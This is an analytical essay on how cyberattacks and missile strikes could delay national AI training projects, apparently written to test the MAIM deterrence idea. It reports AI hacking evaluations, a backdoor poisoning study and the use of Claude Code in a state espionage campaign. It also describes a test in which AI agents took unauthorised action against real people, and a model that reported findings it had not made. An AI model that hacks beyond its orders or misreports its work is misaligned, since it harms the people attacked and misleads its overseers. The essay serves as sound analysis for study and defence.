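Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* summarises estimates by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories for eleven large AI sites in the United States and China. Project Rainier in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws some 751 megawatts, roughly what 600,000 American homes use.

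The table gives rough recovery times for a rich developer. Actual times depend on how scarce the equipment is and what the developer keeps in reserve.

| Part | What stops without it | Recovery from a fault | Recovery if destroyed, with no spare or copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | All training on them | Minutes to hours, using spares | Months to more than a year |
| Power | The whole site | Hours to days | Two years or more for some large transformers |
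| Cooling | A hall or the whole site | Hours to days | Weeks to months for pumps and chillers |
| Software | The run, or trust in its results | Hours to days | Months to rewrite |
| Training data | Further training | Hours to days | Months to collect and clean again |
| Model weights | Use of the model | Minutes to hours | As long as the original training run |
| Staff | Repairs, decisions and new research | Days, while they deal with an incident | Months to hire, years to build up the same experience |

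An attack that cuts off cooling stops a data centre's work but usually spares the hardware. Although a single rack of chips can draw up to 250 kilowatts and heats up very quickly if the coolant stops, the chips normally slow down and then switch themselves off before they burn out.

A developer that lost a site could not simply rent any data centre with free space. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and Help Net Security notes that older data centres cannot house them without rebuilding.

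Hackers can take up a great deal of staff time, though they cannot kill staff as a bomb can. After a break-in, engineers may spend weeks checking systems that turn out to be sound.

### Why theft is not damage

Stealing a model's weights narrows the developer's lead but destroys nothing, because the developer keeps the original and can go on using and training it. If a rival nine months behind steals the developer's newest model, the two are level, provided the rival has enough chips to run it. But the developer's next model still arrives on schedule, and the gap reopens unless the rival can improve the stolen model just as fast or steal the next one too.

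Stealing a model could satisfy a government that mainly fears falling behind, but it doesn't help one that fears the developer will lose control of its AI, since a second group then has the same dangerous system. Theft can also undermine later sabotage, because destroying the developer's copy would no longer eliminate the model.

### How checkpoints limit the loss

Training adjusts a model's weights in a very large number of small steps. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights, the record of recent adjustments that the training method needs, and the run's position in the data. When machines fail, engineers fix or replace them, load the last checkpoint and carry on. They lose the work done since that checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart.

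If a training run saves its progress every four hours and takes two days to restart, a crash sets it back between 48 and 52 hours. Saving more often would hardly help, because nearly all the delay comes from the restart.

Developers get plenty of practice at recovering from interrupted training runs. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training on as many as 16,384 chips, during which the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of the stops. The run still made progress more than 90 per cent of the time, and engineers had to do significant repairs by hand only three times.

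Those failures were mostly of single components at a site that was otherwise working. A saboteur could stop everything at once, which would take longer to fix. Even so, if each attack delays a run by two days, hackers would have to succeed every four days to halve its speed, against defenders who have just studied the previous attack.

Hackers could do much more harm by erasing the checkpoints as well, but developers can easily guard against that. With a common training method, a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights is about 14 terabytes. Staff can send a copy to another city in about 19 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If they then disconnect that copy from the network, it will survive even if hackers wipe every connected machine.

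### Why hidden corruption could cost more

Checkpoints are much less useful when nobody notices the corruption, because the software keeps saving the corrupted model. Engineers who discover it after three weeks have to return to a checkpoint from before it began, losing those three weeks and the two days it takes to restart. If they have deleted the older checkpoints to save space, they may have to start the run over. If they cannot tell when the corruption began, they may go back further than they need to.

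Training runs sometimes go wrong for reasons that are hard to find. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model reports about 20 sudden jumps in the model's error during training. Engineers got past each jump by restarting from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipping some of the data. The same data caused no jump when they fed it to the model at a different stage. This supports the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the unpredictability of training would help hide sabotage.

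But developers already look for hidden errors, because chips sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error. In its report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected such errors to affect training every week or two, and described checks it had built to find the faulty machines. Some of these checks would also catch sabotage that altered the calculations.

Like Stuxnet's makers, a saboteur also has to keep the damage mild enough to escape notice. Developers test their models repeatedly during training, so they would probably notice corruption that made a model clearly worse. Damage too subtle for the tests to detect might not set the project back very far. Three weeks of bad training may not be a complete loss either, if engineers can repair the model with some further training.

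Poisoned training data could avoid detection by affecting the model only in rare situations. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, about 250 poisoned documents made models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish when given a particular phrase, while behaving normally the rest of the time. The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant however large the training set was, and Help Net Security concludes from this that poisoning would be a cheap form of sabotage. The experiment shows that an attacker could plant a hidden fault with few documents, but not that they could waste months of a developer's work.

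No state is publicly known to have secretly ruined a training run, so any estimate of the damage rests on reasoning. The three weeks in the example could as easily be three days or three months.

### Recovery when the machines survive

Accidents at large software and cloud companies give some idea of how fast engineers can recover when the hardware is intact. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, but within a week CrowdStrike reported that 97 per cent of the affected machines were back online. In October 2025, a software fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted websites around the world for about 15 hours.

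Deliberate damage could last longer than these accidents did, because an attacker would try to obstruct the repairs. Still, engineers in both cases restored very large systems without waiting for new equipment. AWS had a very different experience a few months later, when drones hit its buildings.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

On the morning of 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, the shared data centres whose computers companies rent over the internet. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Cooling failures made things worse, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage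 in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

AWS divides the data centres in each region into "availability zones" at separate sites that can back each other up. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so backup plans designed for a local fire or power cut failed. Three large banks, several payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem had outages.

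Many customers recovered far faster than the buildings. Careem moved its services to other AWS regions overnight. EnterpriseAM, a business news site that also went down, moved to another region and restored missing data by hand from its own computers. It reported that several other firms were running again, though Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact centre were still down. Many banks, hospitals and government agencies had to wait for the local sites because, as Christian points out, they must by law keep their data inside the country.

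AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain in late March after more drone attacks, according to *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (Arab News, 2026). A second zone failed in April and took the whole Bahrain region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already set up again in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach, according to AWS's statement in Haranas (2026), *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

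The reports about Oracle, another American cloud company, are much less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit an Oracle data centre there, and that Dubai's government denied it. Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026) reports that debris from intercepted projectiles damaged an Oracle building in the city on 4 April. Nobody was hurt. The building seems to have been offices, so the incident is poor evidence of what a strike on an Oracle data centre would do.

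Months after the strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment, a kind of damage that cyberattacks have rarely done. The customers who recovered quickly were mostly running apps and websites, which need relatively few ordinary servers, while a large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place or closely linked. Justin Copie, who heads a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce AI computing capacity is. An AI developer that lost a site would probably find it harder to move than Careem did.

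### The Ukrainian strikes on Russia's AI computers

In October 2026, Ukraine attacked data centres that Russia used for AI. Between 8 and 11 October, its drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading technology company. They then struck the AI hub of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and a data centre serving the social network VKontakte. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes lasting disruption to banking, shopping, taxi services and AI chatbots. Most of the experts consulted for the report expected repairs to take months or years.

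Yandex's three supercomputers, which train its YandexGPT models, were in two of the buildings that Ukraine hit, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Meduza's early report, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), said that fire and smoke had probably done serious damage, and that soot could have reached the electronics because the cooling systems drew in outside air. Specialists thought cleaning might take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years, because such equipment was scarce.

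On 26 October, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed, that it had already moved them to safer places, and that it planned to train language models on them again once they were back online (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Yandex has an obvious interest in playing down the damage. If its statement is true, drones wrecked the buildings but not the chips inside, and the machines were still out of use for more than two weeks because Yandex had to move them.

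By 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the main functions of all its services, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported. But Yandex said it could not restore 2.84 per cent of the data in its cloud, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers who owned the data had kept no backups there, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

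A heavier weapon can leave no equipment to move. On 19 October, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a Ukrainian data centre owned by the telecoms company Datagroup, which said it could not restore the site (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)). A state that wanted to destroy an AI developer's chips therefore could not assume that a fire in the building would be enough, and would have to choose its weapons accordingly.

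### A worked comparison of losses

Suppose a training run is planned to take 120 days and something goes wrong on day 60. The developer saves a checkpoint every four hours, keeps copies in another city and needs two days to restart. These figures are invented.

| What happens on day 60 | Time lost |
|---|---|
| The run crashes | About 2 days |
| Engineers find three weeks of corruption and have a clean older checkpoint | 23 days |
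| Engineers find corruption and have no clean checkpoint | 62 days |
| An attack destroys the chips, and the run moves to an equally large site in three weeks | 21 days |
| An attack destroys the chips, and the run moves in three weeks to a site half the size | 81 days |
| An attack destroys the chips, and the developer waits 12 months for new ones | About a year |

In the fifth row, the remaining 60 days of work take 120 days on half as many chips. The developer loses the extra 60 days as well as the three weeks spent moving.

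These calculations do not depend on the means of attack. If hackers could wreck a transformer or thousands of chips, the developer would wait just as long for replacements as it would after a missile strike. But missiles have repeatedly destroyed data centre equipment in 2026, while most known cyberattacks have left the targeted equipment working or repairable.

If corruption in a training run goes unnoticed for three weeks, it sets the developer back about as much as losing a whole site that can be replaced in three weeks. That offers some encouragement to a government looking for a substitute for missiles, but the government would have to keep the corruption hidden the whole time and could not be sure until much later that the corruption was doing any harm.

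Spare capacity has the most effect on how long the delay lasts. With these numbers, moving the run even to a site with 15 per cent of the original chips would finish it slightly sooner than waiting a year for new ones. Large developers also use many of their chips to serve customers, and could switch some to training if they were willing to lose the revenue. The main harm would then be to the rest of the business, which would have fewer chips until replacements arrived.

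### Spreading the work over many sites

Engineers usually plan for accidents, which tend to hit one site at a time. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres and was unprepared when Ukraine hit three in four days. AWS lost two of its three UAE zones in one morning. A developer that expects attacks needs enough sites to survive several losses at once.

Suppose an air raid has an 80 per cent chance of disabling the site it targets. One raid then has an 80 per cent chance of completely stopping a project with a single site. If the work is spread equally over ten sites, and raids succeed or fail independently, raiding all ten has about an 11 per cent chance of stopping the project completely. The attacker would still disable 80 per cent of the capacity on average, but ten raids would be hard to present as a limited act.

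Spreading the work helps less against hackers if every site uses the same software and administrators. Suppose one hidden flaw gives hackers a 20 per cent chance of stopping all ten sites at once. That is nearly twice the chance of losing them all to air raids, although the developer might be running again within days. MIRI notes that a developer may use different equipment and operators at different sites, which would make a single flaw less likely to work everywhere.

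Storing data in separate places does not always protect it. In May 2024, a mistake in setting up a Google cloud service deleted systems belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, across two zones. Members could not use their accounts for about a week. Backups that UniSuper had kept with another company helped it recover.

Training one model across several sites creates another weakness, because the sites must keep exchanging results. If a cable fails or one site drops out, the others may have to stop until engineers rearrange the work. Ukraine has experienced a version of this problem. By mid-2022, it had moved more than ten petabytes of data to foreign clouds, beyond the range of Russian missiles. *The coming compute war in Ukraine* (Kaluderovic, 2026) warns that the move also made Ukraine dependent on network links that Russia can disrupt.

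Russia, by contrast, required companies to store data at home, which left all of Yandex's copies within reach of Ukrainian drones. A secret government AI project would face the same choice. Copies abroad would be safer from missiles but easier for foreign governments to seize or steal, and officials might refuse to allow them.

Spreading the work across sites makes it harder for an attacker of either kind to know what it has achieved. RUSI notes that cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs, and that the work can move between regions. Iran probably did not know whether the buildings it hit held anything of military use. A state trying to stop a training run would have to know which sites were doing the training, where the checkpoints were stored and which other sites could take over.

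## Tests of AI hacking and whether AI lifts the old limits

Skilled people carried out nearly all the cyberattacks described so far, and no state has had many such people. Russia seems to have used up its prepared attacks within weeks of invading Ukraine, and Stuxnet took specialists years. AI systems can now do some of the same work in hours for a few hundred dollars. If a shortage of experts kept cyberattacks weak, past results may be a poor guide to what a state could soon do to a rival's AI project.

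### The shortage of experts

Michael Sulmeyer, the Pentagon's first assistant secretary for cyber policy, agrees with the sceptics about the past. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), he writes that people have long called cyber weapons strategic, but that states have almost always used them tactically. He gives three reasons. Attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do. Secrecy rules hinder operations, for instance when a commander lacks the clearance to learn that a useful tool exists. Sophisticated attacks on many targets at once take more experts than states can assemble.

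Sulmeyer argues that AI will ease the shortage of experts more than the other constraints. He thinks this shortage has limited cyber operations the most. He expects that AI agents in particular, systems that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, will make cyber operations much more useful strategically.

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* suggests this change would come once an AI system could run, from start to finish, an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Many copies of it could then attack an entire industry at once.

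More experts would help attackers less if something else limited the attacks. In Ukraine, Kyivstar and Lviv's heating company recovered within days because most of their equipment still worked. With ten times as many hackers, Russia might have caused ten times as many short outages. Sulmeyer's argument is therefore much stronger if many short disruptions can add up to a long one.

### Whether attacks can outrun repairs

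Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyberattacks can do lasting damage even when engineers could easily repair each fault on its own. They compare the speed at which an attacker causes new faults, Va, with the speed at which the defender repairs them, Vr. The defender keeps up while Va/Vr is below 1, but above 1 faults accumulate and the damage becomes permanent in practice.

Suppose a power company's engineers can repair ten systems a week. If human hackers disable six a week, the engineers can keep up. If AI agents disable 15 a week, the ratio of systems disabled to systems repaired is 1.5, and the backlog grows by five every week. After eight weeks, 40 systems are out of action, although the engineers could fix any one of them in less than a day.

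But the attackers have to keep up that pace. If they disable a fifth fewer systems each week than the week before, because the defenders keep fixing the flaws the attackers use, the backlog peaks at seven systems in the second week and disappears in the sixth. If the engineers also get AI tools and can repair 20 systems a week, no backlog forms.

These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Bahrami and colleagues propose taking the attack speed from AI benchmarks and the repair speed from data on how well infrastructure recovers. But a benchmark usually gives the share of tasks a model solved, which can't be converted into faults per week on a defended network.

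Bahrami and colleagues also describe ways an attacker could slow the repairs. An agent that stayed hidden in a backup system for weeks could make small changes to the copies, so that staff who restored them would bring back a corrupted system. Hackers might also break machinery. In the Aurora Generator Test, held at Idaho National Laboratory in 2007, researchers destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by repeatedly connecting it to the grid out of step. Bahrami and colleagues imagine agents causing a different fault at each of many substations, so that operators could not tell what was wrong. The Idaho team attacked one generator in a purpose-built setup, and nobody has tested the idea on a whole grid.

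The damage lasts only as long as the attackers keep attacking, unless they break equipment or ruin every backup. An AI developer would know it was under attack and could disconnect the site from outside networks, which would probably be easier for a training centre than for a bank.

Bahrami and colleagues' best evidence that hackers can strike the same target repeatedly comes from Iran's petrol stations. An attack in October 2021, which they attribute to Israel, disabled about 80 per cent of more than 4,300 stations. Another in December 2023 disabled about 70 per cent, even though Iran had had two years to improve its defences. But two attacks in 26 months are far too few to do damage faster than Iran can repair it. The first attack also came before AI agents could hack on their own, so it is better evidence of what skilled people can do than of what AI can do.

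### RAND's experiments with people and agents

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) from September 2025 to January 2026. The trial gave 157 people hacking challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

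The AI made little difference. On the easiest of three complete attack chains, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically trained participants. Most of the estimated gains were small enough to be due to chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI found that it sometimes refused to help.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

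The second study used newer models and let them act instead of just giving advice, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. It also did not recruit novices, so its claim that they can now carry out such attacks is an inference, though a reasonable one given how little the researchers had to do. One model also saved time by building on what another had done to the target. Neither study included defenders who could notice an attack and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues say future tests will probably need them.

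### AISI's simulated networks

AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's restricted-access Claude Mythos Preview, then did much better than the trend. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test could not measure their limits.

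The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps. Human professionals need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

The same model beat a second range, "Cooling Tower", three times out of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes this range as an industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. This test comes closest to the attacks on data centre cooling that MAIM's supporters have in mind. But both networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them.

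AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started without login details for the company's systems. Their goal was to gain control of the research department's Windows machines by recovering a scrambled version of the administrator's password.

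In results published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

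Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. Even that rate would be remarkable for an attack this cheap, and a state could try again after a failure. The greater uncertainty is how far the result applies to real networks.

A setup mistake in Zero Energy let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they reached protected systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore did not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage.

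In other ways, the test may have been harder than a real attack. The network had no careless users or neglected old machines, which often give hackers a way in, and the models had no internet access. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The next version of the test will assess attackers who start outside the network separately from those already inside.

### Tests on real products

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular with OpenAI, included 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table gives both models' average success rates on these challenges and on Irregular's other tests.

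| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

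Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were only a rough guide. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in part of a common web browser. The browser attack worked only because the testers had turned off a protection that normally contains such attacks.

Neither model was much better than the other at evading detection, a skill that matters greatly for sabotage that takes weeks to prepare. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result, because a carefully designed network can still be weak where two systems connect, even if an attacker could not break either one alone.

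Scores also depend on how recent the flaws are. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench benchmark, but 39 per cent when OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with flaws from the previous three months. Older flaws may be easier because people have published explanations of them. A state that attacked a leading AI developer would more often face the latest software.

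### AI in real cyberattacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets worldwide. Just Security calls it the first known large campaign that AI mostly planned and carried out, with 80 to 90 per cent of the work automated. Anthropic said that only a small number of the break-ins succeeded and that Claude sometimes reported things it had not found. The campaign is good evidence that AI saves hackers labour, but because its purpose was espionage, it did not test whether AI can carry out sabotage.

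Joshua Wallin, a defence specialist at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense (2025) that Claude would be useful "for attacks at scale". He could not imagine it helping much with an intricate operation like Stuxnet, which also required physical access to the plant. The 2026 tests suggest he underestimated what AI can do inside a network, but an agent would still need a person, possibly one it recruited, to carry a USB stick into a building.

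When Anthropic's testers told it to, Mythos Preview also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, Blockport reports. In principle, a state with such a model would no longer depend on a small stock of secret flaws that any software update could make useless.

So far, attackers seem to be using AI mainly to exploit old weaknesses faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

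Developers' safeguards would do little to stop a leading AI power. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the United States and China both have companies that could supply their governments with models without these safeguards. Other countries could use models whose weights anyone can download. AISI found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and the gap later narrowed, though that finding predates Mythos Preview.

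### AI on the defenders' side

The same skill helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. They fixed 68 per cent. Bahrami and colleagues also describe a July 2025 case in which Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw that attackers were about to use, and a fix was ready within 48 hours.

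By late 2026, software makers were fixing flaws in unprecedented numbers. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most large data centres, fixed more than a thousand in October alone. At the start of November, officials had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. The NCSC reported a rise three weeks later, but it involved old weaknesses, so it is compatible with the earlier finding.

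A fix protects only those who install it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). According to Bahrami and colleagues, this is partly because attackers can run AI without restrictions, while companies must meet compliance and purchasing rules before they let it change important systems. They add that an attacker needs only one way in and can choose when to use it, while a defender has to protect everything.

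These disadvantages apply less to the companies that MAIM's supporters want states to threaten. Leading AI developers have some of the strongest models and the experts to run them, while an outside attacker might have only a weaker model. Developers can also test their own networks with the models' safeguards off. However, they depend on power companies and makers of cooling equipment, which may be much slower to find and fix flaws. AI could therefore make a developer's own network harder to attack and leave the power plant that supplies it as the easier target.

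### What remains hard for an AI hacker

The tests offer strong evidence that AI has made hacking faster and cheaper, and that it lets a few people attack many networks at once. They are much weaker evidence that a state could rely on the results of such attacks. Zero Energy ended when the models obtained an administrator's password data. A saboteur at that point would still have to find the training run and its backups, or learn how the cooling plant responds to false commands. AI could read the manuals and build a computer model of the plant, but the model may omit the safety device that starts a spare pump unless the attacker can check it against the real equipment.

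To strike at a chosen time, an attacker must keep access as well as gain it. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that an agent could watch a target continuously, keep several ways in and replace any that the defender closed. This would help with an old problem in cyber operations, but each extra way in is also one more that the defender could find. If an agent keeps ten, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery in a given month, the defender has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that month. The attacker would probably keep some of the others, but the defender would know to look for them.

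Faster agents may also be harder to control. On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safety filters, as a government preparing an attack might do. Just Security warns that an agent that went beyond its orders could reach military systems and make a rival think its nuclear forces were under attack.

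Maschmeyer's trade-offs between speed, intensity and control could remain even if AI improves all three at once, because an attacker in a hurry would still have less time to check what an AI agent might do. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether AI will end this trilemma or only loosen its limits.

They are more confident that AI will make cyber threats believable. A state that reveals a flaw normally can't use it again, but a state whose AI keeps finding new ones could reveal some to prove its skill and still have others to use. Rivals can already get a good idea of what the best models can do from published tests such as Zero Energy. Yet a government that took the threat seriously could run similar models against its own AI projects and fix whatever they found. It would then have less reason to expect the next attack to work, even though it had more reason to believe in the attacker's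 skill.

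## Whether a cyber threat can deter an AI project

A government that believes its rival is skilled at hacking would still want to know how long an attack could delay its AI project, and whether that delay would be worse than stopping the project. The argument that a cyber threat cannot replace a kinetic one has five steps.

1. Cyberattacks rarely do severe, lasting damage to a chosen target.
2. A cyberattack on a leading AI project would probably do no better, so the project would lose weeks or a few months.
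3. A state that hopes for dominance will accept that loss and carry on.
4. A missile strike could cost the project a year or more, and the state knows it.
5. A cyber threat therefore cannot replace a kinetic one.

The wars in Ukraine and Iran are good evidence that cyberattacks rarely do severe, targeted damage. But the best-known exception, Stuxnet, was a peacetime attack on a closely guarded technology project.

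An attack on an AI project might not go the way most wartime cyberattacks have. Many of those were hurried, and a saboteur with two years to prepare might corrupt a training run for weeks before anyone noticed. But developers keep checkpoints and are well practiced at restarting runs. A reasonable guess is that an attack would set a project back by weeks or a few months, but no public case confirms this.

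Whether a state would continue its project despite such a loss depends on what it expects to gain. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would bring dominance. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, because the state could not rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions and the rival could use decoys or keep its weapons off any network. If governments agree with Fearon, a modest threat might be enough to deter them from a rushed project, but their rivals would also have less reason to sabotage it. A state is most likely to accept a short delay if its leaders believe AI would bring dominance, as MAIM's supporters assume they will.

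It is also unclear how much a missile strike could achieve. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats an objection he and two RAND colleagues raised earlier, that without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. An attacker might not need to hit that many. Ukraine put Yandex's three training machines out of use for more than two weeks by striking two buildings. But the leading American developers have many more sites than Yandex, and those sites are much farther from their rivals' launchers.

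Even if every premise holds, it follows only that hacking cannot do everything a missile can, not that missiles would deter the project.

### Whether a delay is enough

In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis tests MAIM against standard deterrence theory and lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which the rival would attack. The developer must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the rival must be able to see when the developer has crossed it, and both must know where it is. The rival must also have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The harm must outweigh what the developer hopes to gain, and the developer's leaders must take costs into account at all.

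Hacking may be a weak deterrent mainly because states lack the means to do enough harm. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. He argues that states would have to add attacks on targets unrelated to AI to make the threat strong enough, which would raise the risk of escalation. He concedes, in MAIM's favour, that cautious leaders may refuse a gamble that will probably fail, even if its average outcome is good.

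Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. The threat would push the state towards methods less alarming than an intelligence recursion, and make it divert money from research to protection. If the state fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have clear evidence of hostile intent and could justify stronger measures.

A threat of hacking can delay a developer even if it protects itself, because the protection also takes time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer expects hacking to delay it by 2.4 months on average. Tightening security would halve that delay, but the extra checks would slow its own work by a month. The total expected delay would then be 2.2 months, nearly as long as before. However, the same precautions would protect the developer from theft, so it might have wanted them anyway.

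This reply changes what MAIM is supposed to achieve, because a rival that is slower, poorer and more careful is still building the system that the threat was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would continue in the face of everything they propose, but their proposals include measures stronger than hacking, so hacking alone would not be what deterred it.

### Whether stopping is any better than being sabotaged

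Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise another objection. A state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or carries on and suffers a successful attack. If the two losses are about the same, the state may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the developer, and both stopping and being sabotaged are worth 0. Even if sabotage is 90 per cent likely to succeed, carrying on is worth 10 on average, which is better than stopping. The threat of sabotage would not deter this developer if there were any chance of the sabotage failing.

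Sabotage can deter only if it leaves the developer worse off than stopping would. If success is worth 100 to the developer, stopping is worth zero, and a successful attack wastes money and ruins equipment worth 20, then carrying on is worth 100(1 − s) − 20s, where s is the chance that sabotage succeeds. This falls below zero once s passes 83 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the threat need not be certain, but with these numbers it has to be very likely to work.

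The developer's choice also changes if it gets something for stopping. If its rival would stop too, and this mutual restraint is worth 30 to the developer, sabotage needs only a 58 per cent chance of success to make stopping the better choice. This is the best answer to the RAND objection, and Hendrycks and Khoja come close to it when they say that threats could lead states to verified agreements. Much of the deterrent effect would then come from the agreement rather than the sabotage.

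### Whether retaliation would deter the saboteur

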